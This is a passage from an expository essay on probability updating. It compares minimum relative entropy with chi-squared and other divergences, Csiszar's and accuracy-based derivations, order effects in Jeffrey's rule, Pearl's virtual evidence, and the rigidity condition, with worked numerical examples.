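Shore and Johnson required the joint posterior for two systems to be a product whether or not the systems are independent. S. N. Karbelkar objected to this in 1986, and Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or based on unreasonably strong assumptions. If you know that two systems are independent, you can impose a product form on the posterior, but consistency alone doesn't require one when you lack that knowledge. Jizba and Korbel (2018) point out in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* that having no information about an interaction doesn't mean there are no correlations.

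On this weaker reading, many more measures pass. Take the sum

Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)]^(1+η),

where η is a fixed number. You minimise it if η is positive and maximise it if η is between −1 and 0. With η = 1 this is equivalent to chi-squared, and as η approaches 0 the solution approaches that of relative entropy. If both the prior and the posterior are products, the sum splits into one factor for each system, and you can optimise each factor separately. Every η therefore gives the same answer whether you treat the systems together or apart. With a uniform prior, these are the posteriors that maximise the entropies named after Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis, which physicists use for systems with strong correlations. For a given η, the two entropies rise and fall together, so they select the same posterior.

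The weaker axiom leaves even more choice than Caticha and Giffin thought. They accept the weaker reading and say that only this family satisfies it. But D(Q||P) + D(P||Q), which isn't in the family, satisfies it too, because it is additive for independent systems and so can be minimised separately for each one.

Jizba and Korbel believe the extra freedom is useful. One of their examples is a pair of qubits, the simplest quantum systems, which can be in any of four states. A measured quantity has a value of 1 in the first state, 0 in the second and third, and −1 in the fourth. The pair is entangled (correlated in a distinctively quantum way) if one state has a weight above 1/2. If all you know is that the average is 0.45, maximum entropy gives the first state a weight of 0.526, which implies entanglement, even though other weights consistent with that average don't. With η = 1, the first state's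 weight is 0.475, which doesn't imply entanglement.

This is a weak reason to change the rule. The same numbers could describe a bet that wins a pound in one case, breaks even in two, and loses a pound in the fourth, and no one would object to giving the win a probability of 0.526. A physicist who wants to avoid inferring entanglement unless the data require it can add the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/2. That constraint is convex, and minimizing relative entropy then gives weights of 0.5, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.05.

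Their more general concern is with systems whose parts constrain each other, so that there are fewer joint states than you would get by multiplying the number of states of each part. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) raises the same concern, with applications in economics and ecology, and advises practitioners to abandon the usual entropy when strong correlations make system independence fail. But Shore and Johnson's axiom applies only if the prior is a product. If you know that some combinations of states can't occur, or that some are more common than they would be if the parts were independent, your prior isn't a product, and minimizing relative entropy keeps its correlations except where the new information changes them.

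In *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (2013), Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that alternatives such as Tsallis's add correlations for which there is no evidence. *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) extends the complaint to Rényi entropy. The table of coins illustrates the complaint, though critics of the axiom could reply that a weak correlation between two coins is harmless.

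### News about a distant coin

The rivals can also do something harder to excuse. A game pays nothing, one pound or two pounds, and you think each equally likely. You learn that the expected payout is £1.50. Minimising chi-squared gives the three payouts probabilities of 1/12, 1/3 and 7/12. Now suppose that you learn at the same time that a coin in another country, which you thought fair and unrelated to the game, lands heads 90% of the time. The joint minimum is:

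| Chi-squared | Pays nothing | Pays £1 | Pays £2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

News about the coin has raised the probability of winning two pounds from 0.583 to 0.6. You are also now certain that the game will pay two pounds if the coin lands tails. Minimizing relative entropy gives the three payouts probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, whether or not the coin is included.

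This test requires only that news about the coin leave the probabilities for the game unchanged, not that the posterior be a product. Relative entropy is the only member of the power family that always passes the test. For η other than 0 and 1, the totals for the game generally shift even if no probability reaches zero.

Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská included a similar requirement in their 1990 derivation of maximum entropy. They considered an agent whose entire knowledge is a finite list of linear constraints on probabilities, and asked which ways of completing that knowledge obey principles of common sense. Under their principle of irrelevant information, constraints about one set of propositions shouldn't affect beliefs about a separate set. Under another principle, obstinacy, learning something your beliefs already satisfy shouldn't change them. In 1992 they also published a justification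 of minimum cross-entropy updating.

Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise the method, though in a context he admits is rather narrow. His argument relies less than Shore and Johnson's on what it means for two physical systems to be independent, and more on which facts are relevant to a question. But like theirs, it applies only to agents whose knowledge consists of linear constraints.

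A defender of chi-squared can still reply that you should have imposed independence on the game and the coin. That restores the 0.583. But a mixture of two independent distributions is usually not independent, so the constraint isn't convex, and imposing it can leave two answers tied, as in the earlier example of two coins that always land the same way. You also have to identify every pair of unrelated subjects before you update, whereas with relative entropy you can leave the coin out.

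### Caticha and Giffin's reply

Caticha and Giffin try to rule out the rival entropies without assuming that updating preserves independence. They require consistency only for systems known to be independent, which leaves η undetermined, and then ask what η could depend on. They argue that it can't depend on the person, because two people with the same prior and the same information should reach the same conclusion.

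Suppose instead that η depends on the system, with one value for something on Earth and another for something in a distant galaxy. If you study the two together, you must use a single η for both, and the results match those of studying them separately only if the two values are equal. The same comparison works for any other system independent of the distant one, so η must be a universal constant. Caticha and Giffin then determine its value by experiment. Jaynes had shown that statistical mechanics follows from maximum entropy, which has η = 0, and the predictions of statistical mechanics succeed for systems in or near thermal equilibrium. Caticha and Giffin conclude that η is 0 everywhere.

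Besides consistency, the reply requires that a single entropy cover both systems at once and that it have this form. Someone who knows that the systems are independent could use one divergence on Earth and another for the distant galaxy, then multiply the results, without contradiction. A single method is convenient, and Caticha and Giffin explicitly aim for one, but you can reason consistently without it.

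The appeal to experiment is weaker. The success of statistical mechanics shows that maximum entropy works with a particular prior over the microscopic states of matter and particular constraints, such as average energy. It doesn't show how a gambler should respond to a report about a die. If experience can determine η, it could also favour other values elsewhere, and Jizba and Korbel claim that it does for the momenta of particles produced in high-energy proton collisions. Rejecting their evidence on the grounds that η is universal would assume the premise they reject.

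By 2021 Caticha was defending relative entropy with a different derivation, which requires independence in the prior to carry over to the posterior unless the new information gives a reason to change it. He stresses that this is a choice about how to design a tool, "not a consistency requirement", and that beliefs which keep the independence may turn out to be wrong. *Entropic Updating of Probability and Density Matrices* (Vanslette 2018) uses the same justification in a derivation that needs only two criteria and also yields the quantum version of relative entropy. Caticha and Vanslette in effect concede Uffink's point about consistency and defend Shore and Johnson's axiom on other grounds.

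Caticha chooses this axiom because, he argues, science would be impossible if you couldn't study one part of the universe without taking account of the rest. But if you receive news about the game and none about the coin, every strictly convex f-divergence leaves the coin's probabilities unchanged and keeps the coin independent of the game. The rival rules go wrong only when there is news about both. His argument therefore supports the axiom only if it also requires that you can ignore the rest of the universe even while you are learning about it. Most scientists do rely on that, since news about unrelated matters arrives all the time.

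### Learning the same facts in stages

Imre Csiszar's 1991 paper *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* gives a different derivation, which doesn't have to start from independent systems. One of its conditions applies to linear constraints, such as those that fix averages. If a later constraint includes an earlier one, updating on the earlier constraint and then the later one should give the same result as applying the later one directly to the original prior.

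The two-coin example shows what this excludes. Suppose you learn only that the first coin has a 1/3 chance of heads. Relative entropy and chi-squared both follow Jeffrey's rule, so both assign probability 1/6 to each of the two outcomes where the first coin lands heads and 1/3 to each of the other two. You then learn that the second coin also has a 1/3 chance of heads, while still accepting the first report.

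| Probability of two heads | Both reports at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Chi-squared | 1/12 | 1/9 |
| Least squares | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Chi-squared fails this test because its result depends on whether the reports arrived together. Least squares passes, but it has already failed the conditioning test. Relative entropy passes both tests.

Csiszar proved that, under some basic conditions, the requirement about stages leads to a family called the Bregman divergences. Each is defined by a strictly convex function F and measures the height of F(Q) above the plane tangent to F at P. Squared distance comes from F(Q) = Σ Q(x)², and relative entropy from F(Q) = Σ Q(x) log Q(x). Another condition leads to the f-divergences. When there are at least three possibilities, only relative entropy, up to a constant multiple, belongs to both families.

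Relative entropy passes this test because of the Pythagorean identity. If P is the prior and Q is the posterior after the first report, then D(R||P) = D(R||Q) + D(Q||P) for every distribution R that satisfies that report. The last term doesn't depend on R, so the R closest to Q under the stricter constraint is also the closest to P.

This is a better argument than the one from independent systems, because it compares two ways of using the same information. It also explains why the coins are independent instead of assuming that they are. In the first stage, Jeffrey's rule keeps the second coin's probability of heads at 1/2 whichever way the first coin lands. In the second stage, updating with relative entropy preserves that independence.

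Someone who prefers chi-squared can still get consistent results by keeping the original prior and a record of every report, and starting again from the beginning each time they learn something. But their current probabilities will then no longer be enough to determine how they should respond to new information. Two people with identical beliefs might have to respond differently because they had heard different reports in the past. Conditioning never has this problem, since it needs only your present probabilities and the new event. If you want a rule for constraints that also needs only your present probabilities and the new constraint, and that agrees with Jeffrey's rule, Csiszar's theorem leads to relative entropy.

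### Choosing probabilities for their accuracy

The arguments so far concern the relations between different updates. Another approach is to start from the purpose of beliefs. If that purpose is accuracy, you could choose the permitted posterior that you expect to be closest to the truth.

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew developed this idea in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism* (2010). They measured inaccuracy by a quadratic score, often called the Brier score. For each possibility, you take the difference between your probability and the truth, which is 1 if the possibility is actual and 0 if it isn't. You then square the differences and add them up. If your current probabilities are P, the score you expect from adopting Q is

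Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² + Σ P(x)(1 − P(x)).

The second sum doesn't depend on Q, so you minimise your expected inaccuracy by minimising the squared distance from P. When experience fixes new probabilities for the cells of a partition, the resulting rule changes the probability of every possibility in a cell by the same amount. If that would make a probability negative, the rule sets it to zero and adjusts the others. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accepted the result and concluded that Jeffrey's rule is illegitimate.

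Suppose a detective assigns a probability of 0.40 to the butler being guilty, 0.59 to the gardener and 0.01 to a passing stranger. A poor photograph then lowers the butler's probability to 0.20, but provides no evidence about which of the other two is guilty if the butler is innocent.

| | Butler | Gardener | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.20 | 0.787 | 0.013 |
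| Quadratic score | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The quadratic rule makes the stranger 11 times as probable as before. If the photograph had raised the butler's probability to 0.50 instead, the rule would have given the stranger a probability of 0 and left the gardener at 0.50. Ben Levinstein replied in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Accuracy and Updating* (2012) that updating this way is irrational and that quadratic scoring is at fault. He argued for a logarithmic score, under which your inaccuracy is −log Q(x) if x is true.

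The quadratic rule also lets a tiny change in the evidence make too much difference. When evidence makes an event certain, Leitgeb and Pettigrew count inaccuracy only over the possibilities that remain, which gives ordinary conditioning. Their rule for uncertain evidence doesn't approach conditioning as the evidence approaches certainty. If three possibilities have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and evidence lowers the third to 0.001, the first two become 0.5995 and 0.3995. If evidence lowers the third to zero, they become 0.625 and 0.375.

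Logarithmic scoring does lead to Jeffrey's rule, but it doesn't lead to minimum cross-entropy updating. If your current probabilities are P, the logarithmic score you expect from adopting Q is

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = D(P||Q) + H(P).

Because the entropy H(P) is fixed, you would be minimising the reversed relative entropy, D(P||Q). When the constraint fixes the probabilities of a partition, the reversal makes no difference, because D(P||Q) is also a strictly convex f-divergence. For the two coins, minimising D(P||Q) gives a 0.130 chance of two heads instead of 1/9, and introduces a correlation. Levinstein's answer to Leitgeb and Pettigrew therefore defends Jeffrey's rule but doesn't support extending it by minimising the usual relative entropy.

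The same score also gives D(Q||P), which is the extra inaccuracy you would expect, according to your new probabilities, from keeping your old ones. Minimising it means choosing the posterior that makes your old beliefs look least bad. That may be a sensible way to be conservative, but it is a different aim from being as accurate as possible.

A more recent theorem, by Bart Jacobs, measures accuracy against observed frequencies instead of a person's expectations. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025) give a shorter proof of it in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*. The theorem applies when your beliefs about something hidden generate predictions about something observable. Using Jeffrey's rule to revise those beliefs in light of the observed frequencies reduces the relative entropy of those frequencies from your predictions.

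In the earlier medical test example, the patient had a 0.2 chance of infection, and 42% of tests should have been positive. Suppose 60% of a large batch are positive. Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of infection to about 0.27, which predicts 46% positive tests, and the relative entropy drops from 0.065 to 0.038. But an infection rate of 50% would have predicted exactly 60%, reducing the relative entropy to zero. The theorem shows that Jeffrey's rule improves the predictions, but not that it improves them as much as possible. It also doesn't cover evidence such as a reported average, where relative entropy and its rivals disagree.

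## Does the order of the evidence matter, and in what form should evidence be stated?

Csiszar's requirement about stages applies when you still accept the first report as the second arrives. If you update on the second report alone, you can undo part of what you learned from the first, and your final beliefs may then depend on which report you heard first.

### When order makes no difference

Diaconis and Zabell give an example in which the order of the evidence does not matter. One of four suspects committed a crime, and you give each a probability of 1/4. Only the first two are left-handed. Evidence raises your probability that the criminal is left-handed to 0.8, so Jeffrey's rule gives the suspects probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Evidence about the criminal's sex then raises the combined probability of the first and third suspects, who are the same sex, from 0.5 to 0.7. Jeffrey's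 rule therefore multiplies each of their probabilities by 1.4 and the other two by 0.6, which gives 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. If the evidence about sex comes first, the probabilities become 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, and the evidence about handedness then leads to the same four final numbers.

The factory example works out differently. You learned that half the staff work nights and that 40% drive, and using both reports at once gave night-shift drivers a probability of 0.3. Someone who uses the reports one at a time gets a different answer:

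| Reports used | Night, drives | Night, bus | Day, drives | Day, bus | Total that is now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, then shifts | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.114 | 0.386 | drivers 0.434 |
| Shifts, then driving | 0.267 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.450 | night 0.417 |
| Both at once | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | none |

The report about shifts changes nothing if it comes first, because you already thought that half the staff worked nights. If it comes second, it raises the night shift's share back to half, because the news about driving had lowered it to 0.417.

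Diaconis and Zabell proved that two Jeffrey updates commute (give the same result in either order) if and only if each leaves the probabilities of the other's partition unchanged. They call this condition Jeffrey independence. The proof is short if none of the probabilities involved is zero. Suppose that one report gives the cells Eᵢ new probabilities eᵢ, and the other gives the cells Fⱼ new probabilities fⱼ. Let P₁ be your distribution after the report on E alone, and P₂ your distribution after the report on F alone. Taking E first multiplies the probability of "Eᵢ and Fⱼ" by

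eᵢ fⱼ / [P(Eᵢ) P₁(Fⱼ)],

and taking F first multiplies it by

eᵢ fⱼ / [P(Fⱼ) P₂(Eᵢ)].

These are equal only if P₁(Fⱼ)/P(Fⱼ) = P₂(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ) for every i and j. The left side depends only on j and the right side only on i, so both equal the same constant. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after an update, so the constant is 1, and neither report has changed the probabilities in the other's partition.

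In the list of suspects, handedness and sex are independent, so the condition holds whatever the new probabilities are. In a two-by-two table with an association, such as the factory's, any change to one pair of totals shifts the other pair. Two reports about such a table therefore commute only if neither changes anything. In larger tables, the shifts can cancel for particular numbers even if the partitions are associated.

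### Keeping earlier reports in force

Williams showed in 1980 that the order effect disappears if each new update also satisfies the earlier constraints, provided that the constraints are linear, like a fixed total or average. If the report about shifts came after the one about driving, you would look for the closest distribution that matches the reported shifts and still has 40% of staff driving. That gives 0.3 for night-shift drivers, and taking the reports in the opposite order gives the same result.

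This follows from the Pythagorean identity behind Csiszar's requirement. Among the distributions that satisfy both reports, the one closest to your current beliefs is also the one closest to the original prior, so you can discard the prior as long as you keep the first report.

When the evidence is a bound, even remembering the report may not be enough to make the order irrelevant. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win, and you learn that the first has a chance of at least 1/2. The closest distribution to your prior is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Then the third horse drops out, and conditioning gives the first two 2/3 and 1/3. These chances still satisfy the bound, so applying it again doesn't undo the earlier change. If you had heard both pieces of news at once, you would have given each of the remaining horses 1/2, because the original prior conditioned on the third horse dropping out already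 satisfies the bound.

Whether you should hold an earlier report fixed depends on what kind of report it was. If the 40% came from staff records, it remains true when you learn about the shifts, and an update that moves it to 43.4% is a mistake. But the 0.8 for a left-handed criminal is your own opinion after hearing some of the evidence, so further evidence can change it. If left-handed people in the town were mostly men, evidence that the criminal was a woman should lower it.

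### Stating evidence as an odds factor

Some philosophers have regarded order effects as a defect in Jeffrey's rule, because two people who learn the same things in different orders can end up with different beliefs. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, replies that this complaint wrongly assumes that the same evidence should produce the same new probability whenever it arrives. As Rudolf Carnap had pointed out in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, a new probability depends on what you already knew as well as on the new evidence, so it can't represent the new evidence alone.

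Suppose you meet a factory employee and start from the original probabilities for shift and transport. You glimpse what may be a bus timetable in the employee's bag, which multiplies the odds of driving by 4/9. The employee also yawns, which doubles the odds of working nights.

| | Timetable first | Yawn first |
|---|---|---|
| After one clue | night 0.417, drives 0.400 | night 0.667, drives 0.667 |
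| After both clues | night 0.588, drives 0.471 | night 0.588, drives 0.471 |

The yawn raises the probability of the night shift to 0.667 if it comes before the timetable and to 0.588 if it comes after, but its odds factor is 2 in both cases. If you recorded the yawn as "night shift, 0.667" and applied that after the timetable, you would overstate the strength of the evidence.

Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule in this form in 1978. Each cell Eᵢ of the partition gets a positive number Gᵢ, and

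Q(A) = Σ Gᵢ P(A and Eᵢ) / Σ Gᵢ P(Eᵢ).

Here Gᵢ is the geometric mean of the odds factors of Eᵢ against every cell, including itself. For the timetable, the numbers are 2/3 for driving and 3/2 for the bus, and their ratio is the odds factor of 4/9. A clue about another partition has its own numbers gⱼ, so using both clues multiplies the probability of "Eᵢ and Fⱼ" by Gᵢ × gⱼ before rescaling. This product is the same whichever clue comes first.

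In *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), Wagner argues that equal odds factors are therefore the right test of whether two people have learned the same thing. Equal factors guarantee the same final beliefs, and they are the only guarantee if the two partitions overlap enough. The factory totals fail this test because restoring the night shift to one half takes an odds factor of 7/5 if you have heard about driving and 1 if you haven't.

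Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's formula by using the ratio of new to old probability instead of the odds factor. This is a subtle mistake, because a probability of 0.3 can double but one of 0.6 cannot. Wagner corrects the arithmetic in Jeffrey's example and shows that changing the order of two updates produces "probabilities" that add up to 441/437. Rescaling them makes them sum to 1, but the ratios then differ between the two orders. Jeffrey found this repair but never discussed the problem in print. Odds avoid the problem because any positive odds can double.

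Evidence about an average can also be stated in either form, as the required average or as the value of k in the exponential solution, which multiplies each probability by exp(k f(x)). Updates stated as values of k always commute. The two forms also differ when the evidence is repeated. For the die with a reported average of 4.5, the update multiplied each face's odds against the next lower face by 1.449. Hearing again that the average is 4.5 changes nothing, but applying the factor again would raise your expected value to about 5.16.

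### Learning the same thing twice

Daniel Garber based an objection on this behaviour in 1980. Field had described the logarithm of Gᵢ as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. If so, the same stimulus should have the same effect each time. You began with a probability of 0.4 that the employee takes the bus, and a glimpse of the timetable raised it to 0.6. You could become almost certain by looking at the bag repeatedly in the same poor light, since a second identical glimpse would raise the probability to 0.77, a fifth to 0.97 and a tenth to 0.9995.

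Wagner answers that Field's formula doesn't need the account of stimuli, and regrets that Garber's example led philosophers to ignore the formula. An odds factor represents what you learn, and you learn almost nothing from an identical second glimpse, so its factor is close to 1. Ordinary likelihood ratios work the same way, because once you have seen the bag, an unchanged second view is equally likely whether or not the object is a timetable.

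The reply succeeds, but it means that an odds factor can't always be reused when you have other evidence, because how much a clue tells you can depend on which clues you already have. For example, it would be wrong to multiply the separate odds factors of two witnesses who conferred before testifying. If you have a full set of probabilities for what each witness would say, conditioning on both statements gives the same result in either order, but the factor for each statement may differ depending on whether it came first. Field's formula guarantees commutativity only if you have judged that the factors stay the same when the order changes.

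In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg ask how you should respond when someone as well placed as you holds a different probability, if you then use Jeffrey's rule to adjust your other beliefs. Of the standard methods, only multiplying your odds by theirs makes the order in which you consult people irrelevant. If you are 40% confident that a candidate will win and consult people at 60% and 90%, you end at 90% in either order. Averaging your probability with each person's in turn would give 70% or 62.5%, depending on the order. However, multiplying odds also means that two people who are each 60% confident should become 69% confident when they learn each other's view, which is reasonable only if they had separate evidence.

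Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, distinguishes how much you trust a piece of information from how probable its content is. Repeating an update made with full trust has no further effect. Conditioning is such an update, and Richardson counts Jeffrey's rule as another, because once the cells have their new probabilities, a repeat changes nothing. With partial trust, you move only part of the way to the full-trust result, and each further independent piece of information moves you closer. If one report takes you halfway, a second independent one takes you to three quarters. On this account, Garber's staring observer mistakenly treats one piece of information as many.

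### What "80% sure" means

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proposed a method of handling uncertain evidence that also uses relative strength. You imagine an extra observation, called virtual evidence, state how likely it would be under each cell of the partition, and then condition on it in the ordinary way. Only the ratios of these likelihoods affect the result.

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, with a longer version in 2005, showed how to translate between Pearl's method and Jeffrey's rule. If the likelihoods for the cells are in the ratios λ₁ : λ₂ : …, the new cell probabilities are

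Q(Eᵢ) = λᵢ P(Eᵢ) / Σ λⱼ P(Eⱼ).

To convert Jeffrey's inputs into Pearl's, you set each λᵢ to Q(Eᵢ)/P(Eᵢ). Both methods then give the same updated probabilities. Jeffrey's rule takes your probabilities for the Eᵢ after you have taken everything into account, while Pearl's method takes the strength of the new evidence by itself.

An everyday statement doesn't always make clear which of these you have been given. Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. You read the result in the dark and are 80% sure that it is positive.

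| | Jeffrey's rule | Pearl's method |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "80% sure" | The result is positive with probability 0.8 | The odds on a positive result rise by a factor of 4 |
| Probability of a positive result afterwards | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability of disease afterwards | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The gap is large because positive results are rare. Before you looked, the probability of a positive result was only 0.0585, and raising it to 0.8 takes an odds factor of 64. If positive and negative results had been equally likely, a factor of 4 would have given exactly 0.8 and the methods would have agreed. They also agree if the observation is certain. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves this in a more abstract setting, where both rules are operations on general probabilistic processes.

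Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting beliefs to match a new state of affairs, and Pearl's rule as improving them with additional information, but admits that this guidance remains vague. In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) give a more definite criterion, recommending Jeffrey's rule if the report describes a distribution for the uncertain quantity and virtual evidence if it describes a likelihood.

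One of their examples is a falling ball whose recorded time is 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This could mean that the true time has a normal distribution around 0.5, or that the clock reads 0.5 and its errors are typically 0.05. Suppose your theory had predicted 0.6 seconds with the same uncertainty of 0.05. Under the first interpretation, your best estimate becomes 0.5. Under the second, you combine the clock reading with the prediction and get 0.55, with an uncertainty of about 0.035.

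Munk and colleagues also give a condition that can show when a report has been misread. If someone's reports are properly formed probabilities, it must be possible to model them as the results of conditioning on some further evidence, so they must average out to the prior. In Jacobs's example, a technician who always ends up either 80% or 20% sure of a positive result can't meet this condition, because the prior is 0.0585 and no average of 0.8 and 0.2 is that low. The technician must be either describing the strength of what they saw or ignoring how rare positive results are.

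Odds factors also limit how much an update can change the odds of any event, and Chan and Darwiche derived a limit that applies to both methods. A Jeffrey update multiplies the probability of every possibility by the factor for its cell. The probability of an event is therefore multiplied by at most the largest cell factor, and the probability of its opposite by at least the smallest. So the odds of the event can't change by more than the largest factor divided by the smallest. The timetable's cell factors were 2/3 and 3/2, so it can't have changed the odds of anything about the employee by more than a factor of 9/4 in either direction. The odds of the night shift changed by a factor of 5/7, well within the limit.

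Relative entropy gives no such guarantee, because it averages over possibilities. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 has a relative entropy of about 0.014, as does raising one from 0.5 to 0.584, but the odds grow by a factor of 10 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. A small relative entropy can therefore hide a large change in the odds of a rare event, which matters if a decision depends on that event.

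### Closer to the data or closer to the prior

Jacobs later found a mathematical difference between the two methods (*Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong*, 2021). By the theorem described earlier, Jeffrey's rule never makes your predictions fit the observed frequencies worse, as measured by relative entropy. Pearl's method never lowers the average degree to which the evidence holds under your predictions. In one of Jacobs's examples, Pearl's method raises the relative entropy from 0.238 to 0.240, while Jeffrey's rule reduces it to 0.221 but also lowers the average degree to which the evidence holds.

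This theorem about Jeffrey's rule is easy to confuse with the earlier result that the rule keeps the new probabilities as close as possible to the prior. In the theorem's medical example, a batch with 60% positive tests raised the probability of infection from 0.2 to 0.27. That number has two interpretations.

In the joint table of infections and results, it belongs to the distribution closest to the prior that has 60% positive results, with a relative entropy of 0.065 from the prior. But part of the rise to 60% comes from a change in the test's error rates. A positive result becomes 95% likely for infected people instead of 90%, and 47% likely for everyone else instead of 30%. If you trust the original error rates, you have to impose them as constraints too. Then only an infection rate of 50% fits, and the relative entropy from the prior is larger, at 0.223.

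Jacobs's theorem keeps the original error rates and uses only the new infection rate. Together, these rates predict 46% positive results rather than 60%, so the updated distribution of infections doesn't fit the data and can't be the closest one to the prior that does. Jacobs points out that the closest-to-the-prior result applies to the hidden quantity only if that quantity completely determines the observation, as a horse's identity determines whether the first horse won.

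Pinzón and Palamidessi's short proof shows why Jeffrey's rule never makes the fit worse. They recognise the rule as one round of expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden values. You use the current infection rate to estimate how many people with each test result are infected, and the total gives you the next rate. The improvement in fit is the sum of two terms. The first is an average of relative entropies, so it can't be negative. The second is zero if you keep the current rate and largest at the rate given by Jeffrey's rule, so it can't be negative there either.

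You can then repeat the procedure on the same data. The infection rate goes from 0.20 to 0.27, 0.34, 0.39, 0.43 and 0.45, and approaches 0.50. In a paper mainly about quantum measurement, *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map*, Sidajaya, Aw and colleagues (2026) prove that repetition leads to the maximum-likelihood rate if the starting distribution gives every possibility a positive probability. This repetition differs from the mistake that Garber described because, after each round, you discard the joint table and predict the test results afresh from the original error rates, so there is still a mismatch to correct.

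The procedure makes sense for a population but not for a single patient. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Pearl's rule with a few tests on an individual and Jeffrey's with many tests on a population, but it leaves open the general question of when to use each rule. If one patient takes the test repeatedly and the errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 3 and each negative result divides them by 7. After 60 positives and 40 negatives, in any order, the probability of infection is less than two in a million. If the same 100 results come from 100 different people, the best estimate is that half of them are infected.

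## Is the agreement with Jeffrey's rule more than a coincidence?

Jeffrey's rule and minimum cross-entropy updating give the same probabilities when experience changes the probabilities of a partition's cells, but their justifications differ. The justification for Jeffrey's rule depends on a judgement about your own beliefs. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey starts with ordinary conditioning, which is right if and only if you now fully believe E and E's relevance to every other proposition has not changed. For uncertain evidence, you must accept the new probabilities of the cells and judge that rigidity holds, meaning that the probabilities conditional on each cell have not changed.

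Minimum cross-entropy updating keeps the old proportions within each cell without asking for that judgement. Diaconis and Zabell called this "mechanical updating".

If you judge that rigidity holds, you don't need relative entropy, because only one distribution meets both conditions and any measure would select it. Even the quadratic score, which led to a different rule in the detective example, then gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, derive their alternative only for people who don't assume rigidity. If you haven't judged that rigidity holds, relative entropy affects which distribution you choose, but you need some other reason to trust the result.

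### When the proportions should change

In *The Art of Learning*, Konek describes a case where rigidity fails. Your left arm starts to tingle, and you fear you are about to have a heart attack. A stranger points out that you have been leaning on your left elbow for an hour, which can pinch a nerve, and you calm down. Before the tingling, learning that you had been leaning on your elbow would not have changed how likely you thought a heart attack was.

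Suppose that among 10,000 people like you, 100 are about to have a heart attack and 1,000 have been leaning on an elbow, and that the two are independent. The table shows how many people in each group have a tingling arm.

| People with a tingling arm | Leaning | Not leaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 80 of 100 |
| No heart attack | 192 of 990 | 128 of 8,910 | 320 of 9,900 |
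| Total | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 9,000 | 400 of 10,000 |

The tingling should raise your probability of a heart attack from 0.01 to 80/400, or 0.2. If you then learn that you were leaning on your elbow, that probability should fall to 8/200, or 0.04.

If you instead record only the change in your probability of a heart attack from 0.01 to 0.2, you can update your other probabilities by Jeffrey's rule or by minimum cross-entropy. Leaning had a probability of 0.1 with or without a heart attack, and both rules preserve this. Leaning is therefore still irrelevant to whether you are having a heart attack, so your probability of one stays at 0.2 when the stranger speaks, which is five times the correct value.

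This happens whatever the numbers are. If a fact is independent of the partition, it has the same probability conditional on every cell. Rigidity preserves those conditional probabilities, so the fact is still independent after the update. Konek attributes this objection to Jonathan Weisberg and thinks it applies almost everywhere. Nearly any observation could result from misleading conditions, such as a pinched nerve or a tinted light, and information about those conditions often becomes relevant only after you have made the observation.

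The obvious response, given in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, is to use a finer partition. Three cells are enough here: a heart attack, no heart attack while leaning, and no heart attack while not leaning. If you give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, rigidity holds and both rules give the right answer. But you then have to work out the connection between the tingling and your elbow yourself, which you might have hoped the rule would do. The paper accepts that the usual examples of Jeffrey's rule are inadequate because their partitions are too coarse, as when hypotheses about the colour of a cloth are used to represent what you learn by seeing it in dim light.

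*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) defends a more modest use of the rule. In Weisberg's main example, a jelly bean looks red, and you then learn that the light is red-tinted. The paper replies that you can apply Jeffrey's rule to one proposition without assuming that every conditional probability is stable. In the case of the tingling arm, you could use the rule to revise your probability of being in hospital tonight if you think this depends only on whether you have a heart attack. You couldn't use it to revise your probability of having leaned on your elbow.

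A defender of minimum cross-entropy updating can rightly say that the constraint was incomplete, as it was when news about a limping horse entered the calculation only as a higher probability that one of its rivals would win. But to find out whether a constraint is complete, you have to ask whether the experience affected anything besides the cell probabilities, which in these cases means asking whether rigidity holds. You can apply the rule without asking this, but the result is correct only if rigidity holds.

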